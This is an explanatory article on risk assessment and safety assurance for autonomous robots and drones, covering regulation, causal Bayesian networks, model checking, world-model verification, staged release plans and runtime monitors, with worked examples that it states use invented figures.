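In Europe, drone flights that are too risky for the simplest category generally need an authorisation, and their risk is usually assessed with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The operator first estimates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A parachute or a similar measure can lower this estimate. The operator then estimates the chance of meeting other aircraft. These two estimates determine which of six levels the flight falls into, and a higher level requires stricter safety measures and stronger proof that they work.

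SORA has no separate level for drones that learn. A causal planner could be part of the evidence, but the operator would have to show that it works as reliably as the level requires. The EU aviation safety agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it would not cover a drone that revised its causal model in mid-flight.

In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small drones require the crew to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, which would set general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. Operators would obtain a permit or a certificate, depending on the risk, instead of seeking a waiver for each kind of operation. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the agency. The proposal does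 not require a causal model, so any requirements for a learning planner would come mainly from those standards.

Neither system was designed for the drone meant to find its way back through a mine. European guidance treats a mine as an enclosed space, like a building, and exempts flights there from the drone rules because the aircraft is very unlikely to escape into open airspace. The people most at risk from the drone are the miners near its return point, so the mine's operator would have to make the safety case under workplace rules.

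## How can causal models help engineers find and measure hazards?

The safety case for the mine drone would have to include an estimate of how likely a crash is in untested conditions, such as a sudden draught while salt dust covers the sensors. Engineers can make this estimate with a causal model of their own, and use the same model to predict what a safeguard would change before building it.

### What a fault tree leaves out

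Engineers traditionally find and measure hazards with fault trees. They put the accident at the top and work down to basic faults. They join the faults with AND gates, where every fault below the gate must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. If a delivery robot has two brakes and each fails on one trip in 1,000, an AND gate gives a one-in-a-million chance of both failing on the same trip, assuming the failures are independent. But if a tenth of each brake's failures come from spills that soak both brakes at once, the chance is about one in 10,000.

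A robot can also hurt someone when nothing is broken, for example if a working camera misses a person standing against a low sun. Engineers call an outside condition that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. These conditions often occur together, as rain and poor light do, so treating them as independent is risky.

Lists of dangerous scenarios provide useful test cases, such as a child stepping out in heavy rain, but they don't show how much the rain adds to the risk or whether a better sensor would help.

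Safety engineers have used Bayesian networks to fill these gaps for some time. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists several examples, including BayesianSafety, a tool that combines environmental influences, machine learning and causal reasoning for cars. However, the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network need only reflect correlations, so the network may wrongly predict a safeguard's effect.

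### A safeguard that makes things worse

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show how this can mislead a designer. They use invented figures for a car's camera system, which misses 5.5% of objects. The weather affects both how brightly objects are lit and how easily the camera recognises them, so it is a confounder. Their probability tables give these rates of missed objects:

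| Light on the object | Missed when the light happens to be at this level | Missed if the light is set to this level in all weathers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright light looks best in the middle column because it usually comes with sunshine, when the camera misses few objects anyway. An engineer who relied on that column might add software that brightens the images. According to the model, this would raise the rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Software that moves the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

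The gain is small, about 11 fewer missed objects in every 10,000. The model also assumes that changing an image's brightness in software has the same effect as changing the light on the object. But brightening a dark image amplifies its noise, so the engineer would still have to test the new software on real images.

### Two sensors that fail together

A larger example in the same paper has two sensors and a program that combines their results. The first sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the second with distant objects and dense traffic. The program nearly always finds an object if at least one sensor does. Gansch and colleagues analysed this system both as a fault tree and as a causal Bayesian network.

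The fault tree implies that the system would never miss an object if there were no dense traffic, or if every object were close. According to the causal network, removing dense traffic would reduce the rate of missed objects to 28% of its original value, and removing distant objects would reduce it to 43%. The network accounts for occasional misses in good conditions and for dense traffic hiding some objects from the first sensor.

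Because of that second link, traffic is a confounder for hidden objects. When objects are hidden, traffic is often dense, and dense traffic also impairs the second sensor. A simple comparison of cases suggests that keeping every object in full view would remove 60% of the misses, but adjusting for traffic lowers the figure to 49%.

Engineers can also use the network to find which conditions are dangerous together. Dense traffic makes a miss 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does, and an object that is largely hidden is about four times as likely to be missed as one in full view. When both conditions are present, a miss is 32 times as likely as when neither is. The paper's tables imply a rise from about 2.4 missed objects in 100,000 to about 76. A small object that is largely hidden is only 9.7 times as likely to be missed, because both conditions affect the first sensor and the second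 can still find the object.

To decide which sensor to improve, engineers need to know how dense traffic affects each one. Gansch and colleagues use a causal model to calculate what would happen if dense traffic affected the second sensor but hid no more objects from the first than light traffic does, a combination that could not occur on a real road. The effect in this case is 82% of the total effect of dense traffic. In the reverse case, where traffic only hides objects from the first sensor, it is 2%. The rest arises only when both sensors are affected at once. These figures suggest that an engineer worried about traffic should start with the second sensor.

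All the figures are invented, although Gansch and colleagues say they resemble a possible real system. The example compares how the two methods rank four known conditions, so it does not test whether a causal network can reveal a condition that a fault tree would miss. Gansch and colleagues say the next step is validation with real data.

### Adding limits on what is safe

A Bayesian network can give the probability of a miss, but someone still has to decide what probability is acceptable. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) put such limits into the model itself. A structural causal world model (SCWM) describes the conditions in which a system can operate safely. Its variables cover the system's surroundings, context of use and internal condition. It combines causal links between these variables, probabilities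 for what is uncertain, and constraints, which are rules in a formal language that a computer can check. Despite its name, the robot need not use an SCWM to choose its actions.

Zou and colleagues illustrate the method by using it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements for automated driving. In a separate article, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) considers a car approved for certain levels of visibility. The safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility during a journey would affect the car's sensors and its ability to stay within its safety limits.

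The hospital robot offers a simple way to see how engineers can get from a constraint to a requirement. The variables are its speed v, the time t that it takes to detect a person and start braking, the state of the floor, and the distance d at which the person comes into view. The constraint is that the robot must stop within that distance:

v t + k v² ≤ d

Here k depends on whether the floor is wet. The robot needs one metre to stop from 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor and two metres on a wet one, so k is 0.44 on the dry floor and 0.89 on the wet one.

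A hazard is any combination of values that breaks the constraint. Suppose people can come into view as little as two metres away. At 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor, the robot must start braking within 0.67 seconds, which gives the engineers a requirement for the detector. On a wet floor, braking alone takes the full two metres, so no detector would be fast enough and the engineers have to lower the speed. At 1 metre per second on the wet floor, the detector has 1.1 seconds.

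This calculation is ordinary physics, and an engineer could do it without an SCWM. With a formal model, though, a computer might be able to trace each requirement back to its hazard and find the requirements that need revising when a condition changes.

Much of this is still a plan. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi are on the team for SAFER-ADS, a project on automated driving in simulated environments. It received £460,000 from the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). A PhD project advertised in AcademicJobs' *Model-based assurance of AI for safety-critical applications* would use SCWMs to generate test cases and runtime monitors, and use operational data to find gaps in the models. The student would explore the hypothesis that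 SCWMs can generate monitors.

### Do causal Bayesian networks support interventions?

Simon Burton, who leads SAFER-ADS, and his colleagues describe Gansch and colleagues' approach as mainly correlational and say it does not support interventions. If they are right, this is a serious weakness, because engineers choosing a safeguard need to predict the effect of an intervention.

The 2025 paper does not fit that description. It defines do(x) as removing the arrows into X, and it compares the resulting probabilities with ordinary conditional ones throughout. One of its measures is the interventional risk reduction worth:

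P(Y) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

where Y is the failure and x_ref is the normal state of a condition, such as "not hidden". A value of 2 means that keeping the condition in its normal state would halve the failures. The comparison of the two routes from dense traffic to a missed object goes further still, since Gansch and colleagues class it as a counterfactual question.

The criticism is fairer when applied to some earlier work. Gansch and colleagues sort previous papers by whether their networks have a causal structure and whether the papers use that structure to answer causal questions. They place four papers in the group whose networks have a causal structure but are used only for correlational calculations, and Gansch co-wrote two of them.

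Burton's side could also point out that the 2025 paper involves no actual interventions. Its predictions come from ordinary conditional probabilities and a graph, so they depend on how accurate the graph is. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and then estimate the probabilities from data. If the experts leave out a common cause, the do() figures can be as misleading as a plain correlation. But the same is true of an SCWM, which also needs a correct graph.

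An SCWM includes explicit limits on safe operation, while the networks of Gansch and colleagues measure how much each condition contributes to a failure. Engineers could use both, with a causal network to estimate how often a system will break the SCWM's limits.

### A speed limit in a hospital corridor

As an example of such a combination, suppose that people sometimes step out of a doorway into the hospital robot's path. The engineers want to know how often the robot would fail to stop in time, and whether to lower its speed limit from 1.5 to 1 metre per second. The braking distances follow from the formula above, and all the other figures here are invented.

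The floor is wet 10% of the time. The robot normally starts braking after 0.4 seconds, but takes one second when its detector is slow. Reflections from a wet floor make slow detection more likely, so it occurs in 10% of encounters on a wet floor and 1% on a dry one. Of the people who step out, 1% do so one metre ahead of the robot, 9% two metres, 20% three metres, and the rest at least four metres ahead.

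| Floor | Detection | Share of encounters | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s | Fails to stop in time | Stopping distance at 1 m/s | Fails to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Normal | 89.1% | 1.60 m | 1% | 0.84 m | 0% |
| Dry | Slow | 0.9% | 2.50 m | 10% | 1.44 m | 1% |
| Wet | Normal | 9.0% | 2.60 m | 10% | 1.29 m | 1% |
| Wet | Slow | 1.0% | 3.50 m | 30% | 1.89 m | 1% |

At the higher speed, the overall chance of failing to stop is

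0.891 × 1% + 0.009 × 10% + 0.090 × 10% + 0.010 × 30% = 2.18%

At the lower speed it is 0.109 × 1% = 0.11%, which is 20 times lower.

Slow detection on a wet floor occurs in 1% of encounters but accounts for 14% of the failures at the higher speed. Engineers who treated the two conditions as independent in a fault tree would multiply the 10% rate of wet floors by the 1.9% overall rate of slow detection, and estimate that they coincide in only 0.19% of encounters.

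The speed limit also has a side effect. The robot spends one and a half times as long in the corridor, so more people step out in front of it. If there are 200 encounters per 1,000 trips at the higher speed, there will be about 300 at the lower one. The engineers can compare this safeguard with others by changing one part of the model at a time:

| Safeguard | Encounters per 1,000 trips | Failures to stop per 1,000 trips |
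|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4.4 |
| A detector that is never slow | 200 | 3.8 |
| A floor that is always dry | 200 | 2.2 |
| 1 m/s on wet floors only | 210 | 2.3 |
| 1 m/s everywhere | 300 | 0.3 |

The new detector looks like a poor investment, since most failures happen when detection is normal. Keeping the floor dry also makes slow detection less common, so it helps more than it would in a model without the arrow from floor to detector. The general speed limit is by far the best option, although its benefit per trip is 13-fold, not 20-fold.

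### How far to trust the result

The speed limit prevents so many failures partly because of how the example groups distances. On a dry floor with normal detection, the slower robot stops in 0.84 metres, just short of the people who step out one metre ahead. If they stepped out 0.8 metres ahead, it would hit them in all four rows of the table. Failures with the speed limit would rise from 0.3 to 3 per 1,000 trips, compared with 4.4 without it. Gansch and colleagues recommend either grouping continuous quantities into categories or describing them by simple formulas, because calculations with full distributions need much more computing power and data. Engineers who use categories should check whether moving a boundary changes the answer.

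The model may also be missing an arrow from the robot's speed to where people step out, because people may be more willing to walk in front of a slow robot. With the distances first stated, the speed limit would still reduce failures unless it raised the share of people who step out one metre ahead from 1% to more than 13%. The engineers could measure that share in a supervised trial.

They can do such a check only for arrows they have thought of. If carts parked in the corridor block the robot's view and nobody has included them in the model, the calculation will not reveal the omission. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that, in the models machines act on, well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong structure. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often things happen,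 so that events given a 10% chance occur about 10% of the time.

Experts may also disagree about the graph. Suppose one engineer believes wet floors slow the detector and another does not. If slow detection is just as common overall but independent of the floor, the model predicts 4.2 failures per 1,000 trips without the speed limit instead of 4.4. This disagreement makes little difference to the decision, while the one between 0.8 metres and one metre makes a large difference. Engineers can run the model under each expert's assumptions to find which disagreements are worth settling by measurement.

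When a disagreement matters and nobody can measure the answer, a structured interview may help. *CausalOps* (Maier, Schlattl and colleagues, 2023) mentions BARD, a Delphi-based method for building Bayesian networks. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The most senior person is then less likely to decide the graph, though the group can still agree on a wrong arrow.

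Another problem is that the tables grow quickly as engineers add conditions. The corridor model needs only four rows because the failure depends on two conditions with two states each. Ten such conditions would need 1,024 rows, or 59,049 with three states each, and most of those combinations would be too rare to measure. Even checking only pairs becomes laborious. The four conditions in the two-sensor example have 45 pairs of states, while 20 conditions with three states each would have 1,710. Engineers can shrink a table by assuming that each cause acts separately, but then they may lose the dangerous combinations they built the model to find.

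There is also little evidence that causal models reveal hazards that other methods miss. The examples from York and from Gansch and colleagues show how to reason about conditions that somebody has already listed. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the potential of causal modelling for writing requirements has not yet been fully explored. It describes software by Fischbach and colleagues that extracts causal statements from written requirements, arranges them as a graph and generates test cases from it. This could save time, but the graph would contain only the causes that the requirements mention.

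In a better test, several teams of engineers would assess the same robot, some with causal models and some with only fault trees and scenario lists. Researchers could then compare the hazards each team found with those that appeared in later trials, and record how long each team took.

### Keeping the model up to date

A hazard model that is accurate when engineers approve a robot can be wrong a year later, for example because cleaners have switched floor polish or the detector's software has been updated. Someone has to notice the change, measure the new values and recalculate every requirement that depends on them.

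Maier and colleagues found no established guidance for companies on how to do this. Most published work describes building a causal model once, for one purpose. They propose CausalOps, which borrows from the way software companies keep releasing and repairing their products. It covers a causal model's whole life cycle, from planning and construction through release and use to improvement, and defines who is responsible at each stage and what documents they pass on.

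The paper describes two ways to fit the process into a company's existing work, one driven by experts and the other by data. An appendix reports on a first use of the expert-driven version in the car industry. Maier and colleagues offer the scheme as a first draft and expect companies to adapt its stages and roles to their own size and methods.

Upkeep is harder when several models describe the same machine. Zou warns that the perception software, planner, simulator, runtime monitors and safety case may each use a different definition of the operating limits or acceptable risk. In the hospital, the engineers might set the speed limit using a two-metre braking distance on wet floors while the simulator still uses the distance for the old polish. The robot could then pass every simulated test at a speed too fast for the real floor.

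## How can the robot's causal model be tested before release?

Passing simulated tests is weak evidence if the simulator contains the same mistakes as the robot's causal model. Engineers can also test the model itself by comparing its graph with recorded data, having the robot try actions at random, working out how much a hidden cause could matter, and proving properties of the plans based on the model. Each check misses faults that another might catch.

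### Comparing the graph with the log

When engineers leave an arrow out of a causal graph, they make a claim that data can contradict. Suppose they add the tilt sensor to the drone's graph and draw only one arrow into it, from wind. The graph implies that among flights in the same wind, high tilt readings are equally common at both speeds. In calm air the sensor reads high on 10% of flights, so the log's 5,600 fast calm-air flights should include about 560 high readings, and the 1,400 slow ones should include about 140. If the slow flights had 210, something other than wind would have to link tilt to speed, such as heavy loads that make the drone lean and the pilots slow down.

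The original graph of wind, speed and loss of position cannot fail a test of independence, because an arrow joins every pair of its variables and it therefore implies no independences. The graph with the battery in place of the wind also implies none, but it leads to the opposite advice about speed. Statisticians call graphs that imply the same independences Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them.

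Good graphs can also appear to fail. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) examined three graphs that specialists had agreed on or had good reason to believe, covering proteins in a human immune cell, the fuel consumption of cars, and delays in a cloud-computing system. At the usual threshold, a correct graph should fail about 5% of its independence tests by chance. These three failed 8%, 50% and 22%, respectively. Unrecorded common causes could explain some of the failures, and the tests are often unreliable on real data.

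Eulig and colleagues therefore shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and count the failures for each shuffled version. They reject the original graph unless it has clearly fewer failures than the shuffled versions. All three graphs passed. The method usually rejected graphs from simulated experts who knew the arrows among only 80% of the variables and guessed the rest. Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)".

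The method works better on large graphs than on small ones. The four names can be placed on the drone's graph that includes the tilt sensor in 24 ways, and two of them imply the same independences. That is 8%, above the 5% threshold, so the graph is too uninformative to test by shuffling. Engineers can still test its independences one by one.

Outperforming a shuffled graph is only weak evidence that a causal graph is correct. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tests graphs against rare anomalies instead of ordinary data. A graph of a cloud system that seemed better than random still failed for several anomalies. But a graph of a laboratory device built for testing causal methods also failed slightly more often than the chosen error rate allows, so failing the test does not prove that a graph is wrong.

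### Trying each action at random

Choosing the drone's speed by coin toss would show which of the two graphs is right. The graph with wind predicts that the drone will lose its position on 10.4% of fast flights and 3.7% of slow ones, while the graph with the battery predicts 4.7% and 6.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between loss rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the engineers need about this many flights at each speed:

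n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 10.4% and 3.7% this gives 225, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 230. The team also needs a site where the drone can lose its position without causing harm.

A trial of this size is enough to show at which speed the drone loses its position more often, but not to confirm the rates the model predicts. If the drone lost its position on 24 of 230 fast flights, the true rate could be from about 7% to 15%. The weather in the trial also has to match the weather the drone will fly in. In calm air alone, the predicted rates for the two speeds are 2% and 1%, and detecting that difference would take about 2,300 flights at each speed.

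Rare harms take too many trials to test directly. By the same zero-failure rule that applies to collisions, showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without that harm. Engineers can instead test the more frequent events that lead to it. In the hospital robot's model, wet floors raise the share of slow detections from 1% to 10%, and about 100 detections each on wet and dry floors would reveal that effect. But even if every arrow in the model passes its own test, the causes may combine in a way that the model doesn't include.

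Engineers can intervene on almost any variable in a simulator. CausalWorld, a benchmark released in 2020, has a simulated three-fingered robot that pushes and stacks blocks. Researchers can set a block's mass, size or colour separately, train a policy on one range of values and test it on another. A policy that has learned the right causes should ignore a new colour but adapt to a new mass.

### Reusing runs that nobody controlled

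Randomised runs can be too slow even in simulation. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) introduced a framework for testing software with runs that were not set up as an experiment. The tester draws a causal graph of how the program should behave, collects runs, and states what effect one variable should have on another. The framework then uses the graph to identify which variables to adjust for, estimates the effect, and compares it with the expected one.

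Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, applied this to CARLA, a driving simulator where a scenario took about 13 minutes on average. One requirement was that a driving program do equally well in a different car. When two programs that had learned to drive in a Lincoln were tested in a small BMW, their average score for avoiding infractions fell by 0.11, on a scale where 1 means no infraction and 0.5 means hitting a pedestrian.

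The team then used only half of the runs, so that no route appeared with both cars. The estimates were 0.115 and 0.102, and the conclusion was the same. However, the Lincoln got the first half of the list of routes and the BMW the second, so if the later routes had been harder, their effect would have been mistaken for an effect of the car. Assigning routes at random would have avoided this risk.

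Another requirement was that a newer version of CARLA should not run more slowly. The numbers of pedestrians and other vehicles affect both how long a journey takes in the simulation and the computing time per simulated second, but the logs do not normally record these numbers. Foster and colleagues therefore used the length of the route as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. They divided the effect of route length on computing time by its effect on simulated time.

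Using this method, the team estimated that the older version of one driving program took 4.47 seconds to compute each simulated second and the newer version took 6.83, so the newer version failed. To check the method, the team also recorded the hidden confounders and adjusted for them, which gave 4.523 seconds for the older version, compared with 4.522 with no correction. Because the confounders barely affected the estimate, this example is not evidence that an instrument can remove a large bias.

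*Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviews 27 studies of causal methods. Seventeen used the methods to interpret test results, 17 used them for debugging, and many did both, but only eight used them to design tests. The review lists untested assumptions among the recurring problems. Many methods assume that the data include every common cause and comparable runs for each setting under test.

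Engineers can also use a causal model to choose which tests to run. *Reasoning-Based Software Testing* (2023) proposes searching the model for inputs likely to cause problems and testing only those. Engineers should still choose some tests at random, in case the model is missing a causal link. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) describes a method that searches for the inputs responsible for a failure. Cyber-physical systems are machines, such as robots, in which software controls physical parts. An earlier version of the method could only consider whether something, such as an obstacle, was present, but the new one can also vary quantities continuously.

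### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When engineers cannot randomise, they have to rely on adjustment, which corrects only for the confounders they have measured. They can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the robot's choice.

Suppose the pilots hurried home as dusk fell, and the dim light also made the camera lose track. Fast flight would then look more dangerous than it is. If dusk is a times as common among fast flights as among slow ones, and multiplies the chance of a loss by b, it can inflate the ratio between the two loss rates by a factor of at most

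ab / (a + b − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula to judge studies in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. If a coin toss decided the speed, dusk would be equally common at both speeds, so a would be 1 and the formula would give 1, which means no bias.

After adjustment for wind, fast flight is 2.8 times as risky as slow flight. If a and b were equal, each would have to be about 5.1 to explain the whole difference. The wind's effects are larger than that. In the log, strong wind is 6.5 times as common among slow flights as among fast ones, and it multiplies the loss rate by 10 at low speed and 15 at high speed. An overlooked cause as strong as the wind could therefore account for the whole difference.

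The drone's choice of speed is much more sensitive to error than the ranking of the risks. A fast flight adds 6 points and a loss subtracts 100, so without a tilt sensor, fast flight averages −4.4 points and slow flight −3.7. If the true loss rate at high speed were 9.7% instead of 10.4%, and the rate at low speed stayed the same, the two averages would be equal. A hidden cause with a and b of only 1.35 could produce an error of that size, so the drone could choose the wrong speed even if the engineers were right that fast flight is riskier.

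They can use the calculation to decide whether to look harder for such a cause, for example by adding a light sensor, or to pay for a randomised trial, but it cannot show whether the cause exists.

### Proving something about the plan

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to meet a precisely stated requirement, such as "the drone gets home without crashing". Like other formal verification, it covers every path through the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes its use in deployed machines. Mobile robots in offices and care homes used it to replan their tasks as their maps changed. In a sea trial, underwater vehicles with plans produced this way were better at collecting data from sensors than vehicles with hand-designed plans.

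A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a drone that has lost its position hovers and tries to find it again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 50%, ends in a crash with probability 5%, and otherwise leaves the drone still lost. If x is the chance that a lost drone eventually crashes, then

x = 0.05 + 0.45x

so x is 9.1%. A model checker solves many such equations at once. On slow flights the drone loses its position 3.7% of the time, so it crashes on 0.34% of them, which meets a requirement of at most 0.5%.

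Suppose the engineers take the loss rate for fast flight from the pilots' pooled log, without adjusting for wind. The log gives a loss rate of 4.7%, from which the checker calculates a crash rate of 0.43% and passes the drone. The correct loss rate is 10.4%, which gives a crash rate of 0.95%, nearly twice the limit. Like the pre-run check in causal circuits, the proof shows only that the computation is correct, so an unsafe drone can pass if the loss rate is wrong.

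Since nobody knows the probabilities exactly, engineers can give the checker a range for each one. It then looks for the worst combination. If slow flights lose their position 3% to 5% of the time, and each attempt at recovery has a 40% to 60% chance of success and a 2% to 8% chance of a crash, the worst crash rate is

0.05 × 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.40) = 0.83%

The drone no longer passes, but it may still be safe. The engineers need better measurements to find out. Existing tools such as Storm can do these calculations. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm's support for ranges and for robots that cannot see their full state. A range that includes zero makes verification harder, according to *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), because it is then unclear whether the event can happen at all.

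Ranges can also be used to check whether a proof still applies somewhere new. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that had to reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 squares, measured the estimation errors in each, and turned them into ranges. From ten starting points, the guaranteed success rate was between 69% and 84%. The agent succeeded every time in four sets of 1,000 test runs, so the guarantee was very cautious.

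The researchers then added a constant bias to the estimates and calculated how likely the new error rates were to lie within the old ranges. The probability was zero in all ten biased settings, where success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and 65% to 78% in unchanged settings. The contrast is clear partly because Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases that they could not classify. Their overall figure is also the median across the squares, so it could be high even if the error rates in some dangerous squares had changed. The size of the squares also matters. In a separate comparison, halving their width raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, although the agent had not changed.

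### Replacing the camera with a model

A proof about how a camera-guided robot will behave requires a model of what the camera will see. In recent work, this model is a neural network that generates an image for each position of the robot. These networks are world models, but not necessarily causal ones.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. Their model generates colour images from the car's distance and speed, plus a few physical conditions such as the lighting. They divided the starting distances and speeds, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified only if the car stops in time from every distance and speed in it, for every image the model can generate.

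In 550 hours on a graphics processor, the method verified 4,677 cells and found a failure in 3,498. It left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all because the team had not yet analysed them. The controller could not have prevented most of the failures. Based on the paper's braking figures, even full braking from the first moment could not stop the car in time for starting conditions equivalent to about 3,150 cells.

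On a simpler greyscale version with an older image generator, the method resolved every cell, while the best previous method left 38% unresolved. But more accurate networks can be harder to verify, so a team that wants a proof may be tempted to choose a less accurate one. In ten hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells for a small network that estimates distance from the image, but only 10 for a larger network with less than half the error.

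Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* by generating exactly one image for each position. On four simulated tasks, the range of possible outcomes was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that adds random variation. A better way of dividing up the starting conditions also cut the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18% on a pole-balancing task. Because each position has only one generated image, the proof does not cover the different images a camera could record from the same position, for instance at noon and at dusk.

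All these proofs apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model on simulated pictures, and they say that no formal guarantee links it to the camera it replaces. Geng and colleagues measured the gap by running the system with the original images and with the generated ones. On the braking task, the paths differed on average by 4.45% of each variable's range across 20 starting points. This average does not limit how large the gap can be from another starting point.

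Accurate predictions would not be enough to show that the robot is safe either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner tends to pick the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, and that when engineers use a world model to judge a robot, its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of that robot. If the hospital robot's braking model also runs inside the simulator, the simulator will share any error in the two-metre figure, so the tests will not reveal it.

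A proof, like test mileage, may no longer apply once the robot updates its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a predictive model together with a formally checkable version of it. This is still a research direction, so for now engineers would do better to freeze the model during testing.

### A release plan for the hospital robot

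The delivery robot with a speed limit of 1 metre per second is an example of how the checks work together. Its model predicts that the robot will fail to stop for someone 0.3 times per 1,000 trips. This example assumes that the robot is light and padded, and that the hospital will accept at most one such failure per 1,000 trips. The thresholds below are illustrative and follow from the invented figures in the corridor model.

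| Stage | Evidence that permits the next step | Result that stops the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The predicted failure rate is below the limit, and the logs agree with the graph's missing arrows | A failure that the model treats as impossible, or a disagreement with the logs that nobody can explain |
| Empty corridor with dummies | 100 detections on a wet floor and 100 on a dry one, in random order, match the model, and so do the stopping distances | 18 or more slow detections on the wet floor, or a normal stop on a dry floor that takes more than one metre |
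| Supervised trips among people | 1,000 trips in which people step out about as far ahead as the model assumes | Eight or more people stepping out within one metre, one within 0.84 metres, or any contact |
| Use in one ward, then in others | At most four failures to stop in 10,000 trips | A fifth failure |

The engineers also use the simulation to calculate the worst case. If wet floors, slow detection and people stepping out one metre ahead were each twice as common as estimated, the robot would fail 1.3 times per 1,000 trips, which is above the allowed failure rate. The next two stages therefore have to reduce the uncertainty in those three estimates. At this stage, the engineers should also ask what hidden cause could reverse their choice of speed limit.

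The engineers can randomise safely in the empty corridor. They toss a coin to decide whether to wet the floor, so that the time of day or the state of the battery cannot explain a difference between wet and dry floors. If the model's figure of 10% is right, 18 or more slow detections in 100 would happen only about 1% of the time.

During the supervised trips, an attendant walks behind the robot with a stop button, and the engineers count each time the attendant makes a stop that the robot would have missed. They also measure how far ahead of the robot people step out, which tests with dummies cannot show. The model predicts about 300 encounters, three of them within one metre. If the model is right, the chance of eight or more within one metre is again about 1%. A single person stepping out less than 0.84 metres ahead would matter more, because the robot cannot stop in that distance even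 on a dry floor. A thousand trips without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of three per 1,000 trips, so the robot should start in one ward.

Requiring a perfect record in that ward would be a mistake. It takes about 3,000 trips without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one per 1,000, and a robot that performs exactly as predicted would have only a 37% chance of passing that test. A test that allows up to four failures in 10,000 trips would show this with the same confidence, and that robot would have a 77% chance of passing.

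The engineers should write down the thresholds before each stage begins, so that nobody can relax them after poor results. They should also keep the robot's causal model fixed during a stage and restart the count if they change it. The robot goes back to simulation after a software update, and it goes back to the empty corridor for new braking tests if it will work in a ward with a different floor.

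## What protects people when the model is wrong in operation?

A robot can pass every stage of the release plan and then, in its first week on a ward, meet something that its causal model leaves out, such as linen carts parked beside doorways. Suppose the model predicts that 1% of the people who step out will do so within one metre of the robot, and after a month that figure turns out to be right. But it is an average. Where a cart hides the robot from view, 30% of people step out that close, and elsewhere only 0.4% do. If there is a cart at 2% of encounters, the overall share is

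0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% = 1.0%

The model's probability is well calibrated on average but 30 times too low beside every cart. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* concludes that a machine's predictions should inform its safety mechanisms but stay separate from them.

Three mechanisms commonly protect people when the model is wrong. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold. A safety filter checks each proposed action against safety limits and changes or blocks any that would exceed them. A fallback controller is a simpler program that takes over when the main one reaches its limits.

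### Checking that the conditions still hold

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build a monitor for a car that parks itself. The car must not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. Their method works like this:

1. Engineers list what the car has to be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and which outside conditions each ability depends on.
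2. They start from a hazard, here a failure to detect an object, and use a fault tree to trace the events that could lead to it.
3. They divide each condition into measurable ranges. Rain is heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, for example, and the worst of five fog levels means visibility below 60 metres.
4. They turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, and experts fill in its first probability tables.
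5. While the car drives, the network takes in the current weather, road type and speed, and computes how much confidence the detector deserves.

The network also accounts for how many training images show the relevant situations and how much the detector's output varies when random parts of the detector are switched off.

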